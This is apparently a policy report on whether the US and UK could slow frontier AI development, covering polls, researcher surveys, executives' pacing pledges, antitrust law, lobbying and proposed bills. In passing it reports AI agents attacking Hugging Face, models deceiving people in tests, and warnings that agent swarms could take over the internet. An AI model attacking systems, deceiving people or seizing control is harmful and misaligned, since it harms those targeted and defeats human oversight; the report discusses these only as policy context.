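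Still, the small group of voters who put AI first could matter in close races. Brad Carson, who leads a network of super PACs that favor AI safety, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which have seldom been most voters' top issue but have blocs of single-issue voters large enough to swing elections. Those blocs took decades to build, though. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that safety groups have at least begun to compete on money.

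### An issue without a party

Neither party has much of a lead in public trust on AI. Labow reported that in September 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. An NBC News poll from early March, covered by The Washington Times (2026), also found that voters trusted neither party to deal with AI.

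Parties like to campaign on issues where voters already prefer them. The political scientist John Petrocik called this issue ownership. Republicans have usually gained by talking about crime and Democrats by talking about health care. Neither party owns AI, so neither can be sure of gaining by drawing attention to it. But the first party to win voters' trust on AI could gain a lot.

Even so, voters do have partisan instincts about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the largest share for any of the eight. But 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a 65-point gap that is very large even though it was the smallest in the survey.

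*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, published in September, Hashim and colleagues argued that his opposition to a slowdown would hurt him politically. They cited a poll in which 65% of swing voters believed AI executives were telling the truth about the dangers. The argument is plausible, but a president loses votes only among people who might otherwise have supported him, and many of the 67% surely disapprove of Trump on everything.

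AI may play a bigger role in the 2028 presidential race. The day after the midterms, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called AI the election's number-one issue (Lehane 2026, *2028*). But he has an interest in shaping what candidates say about AI, and the salience figures give his claim little support. Transformer's poll on the 2028 election, published in December, carried the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. This finding is more direct than most because it concerns a slowdown and an office with the power to pursue one, but it doesn't show how many people would abandon their party's candidate over the issue.

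People can distrust AI companies without wanting to slow them down. When executives asked for government oversight in September, Vice President JD Vance, a leading potential Republican candidate, said the request felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker attributes his suspicion to a worry that heavy regulation would shut out smaller competitors and give China an advantage. Voters who dislike the big AI companies could find that argument as appealing as the case for a slowdown.

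### The case that low salience helps

Some observers of Congress think laws are easier to pass when they get little public attention. In 2021, Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon called this "Secret Congress" and argued that the two parties cooperate more than people realize, but mainly on subjects that stay out of the headlines. Research by the political scientist Frances Lee supports part of this argument. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), she found that senators divided more sharply along party lines once a president had taken up an issue, even when the issue had little to do with ideology. On this view, making AI a major campaign issue could destroy the bipartisan agreement that makes a slowdown look possible.

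The US government has restricted the AI industry without public pressure before. In October 2022, the Biden administration limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, at considerable cost to Nvidia. Few voters had asked for the rule or knew about it, but it didn't need public demand because national security officials wanted it and had the legal authority to impose it. The government could adopt release approval for frontier models in a similar way, since it would be a technical testing rule that most voters would never notice.

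Unlike the chip rule, however, a slowdown does not have the president's support. In September, Trump called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. While he holds that view, a quiet agreement among officials and companies can't accomplish much. But because so few people base their vote on AI, he would also lose little support by changing his position.

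## Do AI researchers, officials and legislators support slowing down?

AI researchers are more divided about slowing down than the public is. In the largest survey to ask them which pace they preferred, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. President Trump has moved toward accepting some guardrails but still opposes strong regulation. The legislators who have publicly called for a ban on superintelligence are mainly progressives in the US Congress and backbenchers in the UK Parliament, and they can't pass one without their leaders' help.

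### What surveys of researchers found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put the most direct question to researchers in autumn 2023. It contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% of them took part, 2,778 in all. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these answers:

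| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| No change from the current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Researchers were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That removes the main argument against slowing down, which is that a rival would carry on, so the question's wording, if anything, favored the slower options.

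Many researchers who see a serious danger still don't want to slow down. In the same survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that group, about two-fifths of it would still have preferred the current speed or a faster one. More respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority (70%) than wanted slower progress.

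These answers are now three years old. At the time, the researchers' combined forecast was that AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. That forecast has already turned out to be far too slow, and people who have seen this may now want a different pace.

University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024, emailing 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses in the analysis came from about 4% of the people invited. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports that about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. A researcher who is happy with the current pace could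 also disagree with that statement, so the 40% is better read as a rough upper limit on support for slowing down. The figure is close to the 35% that AI Impacts found.

When the UCL team asked researchers in 2024 for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 1.6% named the speed of development and 1.0% named the possibility that progress would stall. About 3% named existential risk, and 11% named malicious use. About half thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to worry about existential risk.

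Both surveys may have missed important groups. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues AI Impacts used left out other leading venues for work on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organizations. Neither survey provides much evidence about the views of the relatively few people who train frontier models.

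For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Safety specialists seem more cautious than their colleagues. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, most safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". However, only about ten of the respondents (9%) were safety researchers.

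The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts on what they expect to happen, but not on how fast they would like it to happen. Other surveys suggest that researchers would accept rules more readily than a halt. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts, who, like the public, wanted more regulation. Of the five forms of slowdown, release approval fits these answers best.

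### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that gives a very different impression of scientific opinion. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

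A list of signatories can't show what share of researchers agrees, because it records only the people who said yes. Nobody knows how many researchers read the statement and declined, or never saw it. To build its survey sample, the UCL team identified 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers. Even if all 50,000 signatories had been in that group, they would have made up only 30% of it, and many were actors, clergy, business people and members of the public. Researchers who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, either. Estimating the share who agree would require asking a random sample of researchers and counting the refusals.

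People also sign statements that they don't fully agree with. *Why They're Worried* (2023) drew on interviews with people who had signed the institute's earlier letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Many of them thought such a pause was neither realistic nor the best solution, but signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

The 2025 statement is closest to a binding limit, since developers could keep improving their models until they approached superintelligence. But if researchers remain as divided as they were in 2023 and 2024, a ban that stays in place until they reach a consensus could last a very long time.

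### Officials and President Trump

Surveys of officials provide little evidence on whether they support slowing AI down. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. The respondents expected AI to benefit innovation but also to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt unprepared to make decisions about it. Local officials can reject a proposed data center, but they have no authority over frontier training. Comparable surveys of federal civil servants are hard to find, and civil servants have to carry out the president's policy whatever their own views.

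Trump's public position changed over about nine weeks in the fall of 2026. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later, he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Then, on November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

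His description of the danger changed more than his policy did. A president who thinks AI carries real risks has more reason to act than one who calls them a hoax, and "guardrails" could include some testing before release. But his condition about China rules out a national halt unless China also stops, and his opposition to robust regulation rules out most binding limits. He was speaking to different audiences, so the November remarks may not reflect a settled view.

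The British government has moved in a similar direction, from a different starting point. In September, Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what talks the government was holding on international regulation of superintelligence. Its written answer said that the UK was committed to regulating most AI systems "at the point of use" through existing regulators. Such rules do not directly affect training. By November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was telling a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. A deal based on human control would not necessarily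 slow anything, because a developer could move fast and still claim to respect that principle.

### Members of Congress

Many members of Congress became alarmed about AI in September 2026, but they did not agree on what to do. After people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little agreement on whether or how Washington should intervene. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw a broader willingness to regulate AI but no quick path to a law.

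The best-known supporters of a ban are on the left. On September 23, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the plan as a line drawn by leading progressives, and Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) quoted Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the subject. Sanders also wants to pause advanced AI, which puts him closest to supporting a national halt, while the Democrats who asked for "safeguards" could be satisfied with much less.

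Republican votes would still be needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. A bipartisan AI caucus has formed, and Newsweek quoted Sanders as saying people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up". But members can join an AI caucus without supporting any limit on AI development.

### The campaign in the British Parliament

British politicians have left a clearer record, because the campaign group ControlAI has asked them one by one to sign a statement. The group began this work in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By May 5, 2026, it had 125 signatories, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, whose authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Of these signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Those in the Commons made up about 7% of its 650 members.

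The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a ban or pause, so a politician who wanted only mandatory testing could sign it. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign still had just over 125 supporters at the end of July.

In September, after the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, more than 70 MPs and peers made a stronger request. They wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The drop from 93 names to just over 70 suggests that a ban has less support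 than regulation, although the letter appeared only three days after the bill, which left little time to collect signatures.

The support crosses party lines far more than it does in Congress, but it is concentrated among politicians outside the government. The government rejected Sobel's bill, which ControlAI drafted. Private members' bills like this one, which ministers don't introduce, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Ministers also hear much more from the industry. Lgonza's post counts at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies over about 15 months, and roughly one with ControlAI.

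### Private views

About half of the politicians who did not already support ControlAI's statement signed it after a briefing. Some of the rest must have disagreed with it, while others may have agreed but not wanted to be linked to a claim about human extinction. The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding unpopular opinions "preference falsification" and argues that it can make political change look sudden, because people who kept quiet join in once enough others have spoken. If many legislators privately want to slow AI, a few prominent ones saying so publicly could lead many more to do the same.

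Public statements can also overstate support for a slowdown. The signers of the 2023 letter were less committed to a pause than their signatures implied, and a legislator in an election year may sound more alarmed than they are. Researchers at AI companies, by contrast, could be less willing to criticize the pace of progress under their own names because their salaries and shares depend on it continuing. Anonymous surveys reduce that pressure, but so few researchers answer them that the results may not be representative.

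Political scientists use list experiments to estimate hidden opinions. Half of the participants see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "Congress should pause frontier AI training". If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.7, about 30% support a pause, and no individual has revealed a position. But Congress is too small for a precise estimate. Even if all 535 members took part, the margin of error would probably be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

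## Do AI companies want to slow down, and how much can they block?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Amodei and Altman both said they did not mean stopping, and the longest delay Anthropic has announced since is about six weeks. Companies that oppose slowing down can defeat a voluntary agreement by staying out of it. They have less control over legislation, although Congress usually finds it easiest to do nothing.

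### What the executives agreed to

The essay came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

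The first of the three steps in his plan is to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The other two are for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In the essay, Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators can report what a company does but can't slow it down.

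Altman made the same promise, and over the next few days he explained what he meant by pacing. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him saying that progress will still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to go ahead with.

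Altman's standard is hard to hold a company to because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the nonprofit evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. If safety work stretched the doubling time to five months, task length would still grow more than fivefold, and outsiders might not notice the difference.

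Musk's endorsement was "Dario is right", which committed SpaceXAI to nothing. Berkowitz pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.

Hassabis had described the rules he wanted in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them with those of the other two:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it under federal supervision, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become mandatory.
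- Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries, companies and safety standards.

These are mostly schemes for certification or release approval, and none of them sets a limit on speed.

Anthropic had gone further in June, when it said in an essay on self-improving AI that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) reported that the condition covered several well-resourced labs in more than one country. By November 30, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a company can offer to join a pause it doesn't expect to happen. But an offer with such a demanding condition commits the company to little.

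### The opposition

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on September 15 that companies already have good reason to make AI safe, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without calling on everyone else to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

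His argument works for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker when AI harms someone other than the customer. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different product, because it was not the one using the agents. Customers also can't see how a company uses an unreleased model in its own research.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang has a financial interest in speed. His claim also conflicts with Altman's statement that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs.

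Neither man objects to a company slowing down on its own. In late September, Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg still thought AI firms could pause development over safety concerns. The executives differ mainly over whether companies should act together and whether the law should make them.

| Executive | Slowing their own company | Coordinating with rivals | New federal rules |
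|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, with government support | Yes, including power to block releases |
| Altman | Yes | Yes, without waiting for Congress | Yes, if they are consistent nationwide |
| Zuckerberg | When safety requires it | No | Relies on market incentives |
| Huang | When a product is unsafe | No | Unnecessary |

Some investors and supporters of open models suspect that the plan would help Anthropic dominate the industry. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to stop open source and concentrate power in his own company. Anyone can download an open model and run it themselves. If a danger emerges later, a company that sells access online can patch its model or switch it off, but no one can recall downloaded copies. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand more proof of safety before an open release.

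An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compared this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require. A testing law could reduce the problem by exempting models well behind the frontier, but it would still apply to any open developer that caught up.

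### What the companies have done since September

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

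Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not prompted by a security incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's four-month doubling time for task length held and a six-week delay carried through fully to the finished model, the tasks it could complete at any given date would be about a fifth shorter than without the delay. One such delay sets a company back but doesn't change its rate of progress afterwards.

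Meanwhile, the companies have continued to release stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August because of cybersecurity concerns, but had released it by November. Neither company broke a promise by doing so, since both executives had said progress would continue.

Measurements of capability don't show a slowdown yet. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR found that OpenAI's base models' errors in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Most of the period since early 2026 came before the September call, so the figure can't show whether pacing has had any effect. But from that pace, the companies could slow down a great deal and still move faster than they did two years ago.

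OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, ABC News reported. Anthropic listed its shares in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit and gives them some legal protection if they choose to delay a model. But its new shareholders bought into a company that, according to Karpf, had been boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. That is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output, and Anthropic probably could not win much of it without far more capable models.

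### The antitrust problem

Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually in that group, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to produce something.

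Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

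The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. It is higher if they all sign contracts with the same auditor, and highest if they sign an agreement with each other. But the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

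Altman's view that companies need not wait for an exemption holds for safety cases and monitoring, which OpenAI can adopt alone. Sharing test methods with rivals is probably also safe if each company still makes its own training decisions. But his view applies much less to a shared capability ceiling or a common timetable for training runs, which are closer to the limits on progress that Amodei wants.

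The first legal challenge came within days. On September 21, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than a few supportive social media posts. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, showing that rivals behaved alike isn't enough, since they may have acted independently for the same reasons. But even a weak case can discourage companies from cooperating, because a company that loses an antitrust suit pays triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

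Antitrust specialists mostly oppose giving the companies an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of them in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

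A business review letter would reassure companies about a Justice Department lawsuit, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue. American approval would not settle the legal question abroad either. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask" for a waiver.

The cleanest solution to the antitrust problem is a law that requires developers to stop at a given capability threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Antitrust law therefore makes companies that want to coordinate more dependent on Congress, where their opponents have more ways to stop them.

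### Lobbying and super PACs

Opponents of a bill need fewer people than its supporters do, since 41 senators or the president can usually block it. Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill but may face resistance from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta also lobbies on many other subjects, including privacy and child safety, so its advantage on AI is smaller than these totals suggest. Meta still has the largest lobbying operation of the three, and it is the only one of them that opposes a coordinated slowdown.

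The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, a year before OpenAI's chief executive called for pacing. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, part of Brad Carson's network of groups that favor AI safety.

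Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, who lost. Spending on that scale can also frighten politicians in other states who are never targeted. Win rates are a poor measure of this influence. About nine in ten of the candidates Fairshake supported in 2024 won, but a super PAC can improve its record by supporting likely winners, such as House incumbents, more than 90% of whom usually win.

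The threat is weaker now that pro-safety groups have money too and candidates in both parties have campaigned against technology companies.

Companies have had more success blocking laws than getting them passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. He needs a majority for a particular set of rules, so Meta and Nvidia can block him as long as supporters of regulation disagree about which rules they want.

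### The economy's dependence on AI investment

Companies can influence policy without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in a democracy because governments rely on private investment for jobs and growth. Officials who fear a downturn will avoid policies that might scare investors away.

AI companies now have a good deal of this power. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

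Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic alone has about $895 billion in future commitments and had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The company can afford them only if it keeps growing quickly, so a long pause, unlike a six-week delay, could threaten its survival.

The wider economy depends on AI less than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US economic output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the related stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the money goes to imports. Even losing the full 0.6% would do far less damage than the 2007–09 recession, when output fell by about 4%.

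Politicians may worry more about the stock market, since millions of voters have retirement savings in technology companies. A sharp drop after a new AI law would give the law's opponents an easy argument. CNN reported on November 5 that technology shares fell after the midterms, but a single fall can have many causes, so it isn't good evidence that investors expected a slowdown.

AI companies could slow frontier training without building fewer data centers, because they also need them to run existing models. At a conference in September, Amodei said businesses were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could offer even if its progress froze. If so, AI companies could keep growing for years with the models they already have. Their share prices could fall anyway, because investors are also paying for models that don't exist yet.

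### Sincere alarm or self-interest?

Critics were questioning Anthropic's motives before September. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that when the company warned in June about AI that improves itself, skeptics thought the warning could be a business strategy to attract regulation to frontier AI while Anthropic kept racing to develop it.

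Self-interest could explain several of the responses in September, but it is not a very useful explanation if it predicts both support and opposition from companies in similar positions. The leading company gains from rules that its rivals find harder to follow, and companies that are behind gain if the leader slows down. But Meta is also behind and opposes a coordinated slowdown.

Anthropic's policy proposals are better evidence. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted regulation to protect it would probably ask for nearly the opposite, a single national law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies.

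However, Anthropic's leaked draft of federal legislation fits the self-interested reading better. In early December, Amodei admitted that its provisions on overriding state law were too broad, according to a report on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also said the company should not have made the text look like a complete bill, but denied that it had given up on stricter regulation. It may have been a mistake, as he says, but a draft written for lawmakers deserves at least as much weight as an essay written for the public.

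There is also reason to doubt that the alarm is sincere. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and six weeks is a short delay for someone who believes that. He answers that Anthropic can do more good by staying near the front and setting an example. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

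The evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. Amodei has made some real sacrifices, which suggests that he is worried, but he also runs a company that could not easily survive a long pause. There is less evidence about Altman, and almost none about Musk, who has promised nothing. A better test would be a choice that requires a bigger sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model while a rival sells an equally good one, or supporting a strict federal bill that leaves state laws in place. Amodei says it will soon be clear that Anthropic supports the measures it has promised to support.

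## What have legislatures proposed, and what has passed?

No American legislature has passed a law that limits how fast companies may develop frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed no such law, but by early December 2026 its members had written several bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, and one that would let it limit how quickly capabilities grow.

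Under a slowing law, an official can make a developer wait before going ahead with a dangerous model, even if the developer has published everything it has to, whereas a transparency law would let the developer proceed.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on pace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until a new department makes rules | Unveiled September 23 |
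| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Allows limits on capability growth and emergency halts | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Requires approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Allows the government to block dangerous models | Summary published November 19 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Requires federal testing | Stalled in September |
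| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Allows emergency shutdowns | Stalled in September |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (Democrat) | None directly | Proposed |

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar goes furthest. According to Roll Call, it would:

- ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity
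- ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions
- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules
- require developers to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public release
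- direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence

The clause on precursors may be the strictest. Researchers have already observed current models deceiving people in tests, so read literally, it could ban products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its scope would depend largely on how the department defined "capacity".

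The pause has no fixed length. Federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule, and this agency would first have to hire its staff. A president could shorten the pause by issuing minimal rules quickly, or prolong it by letting the rulemaking proceed slowly.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill also lacks the support of some groups that want regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach".

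### Three frontier bills

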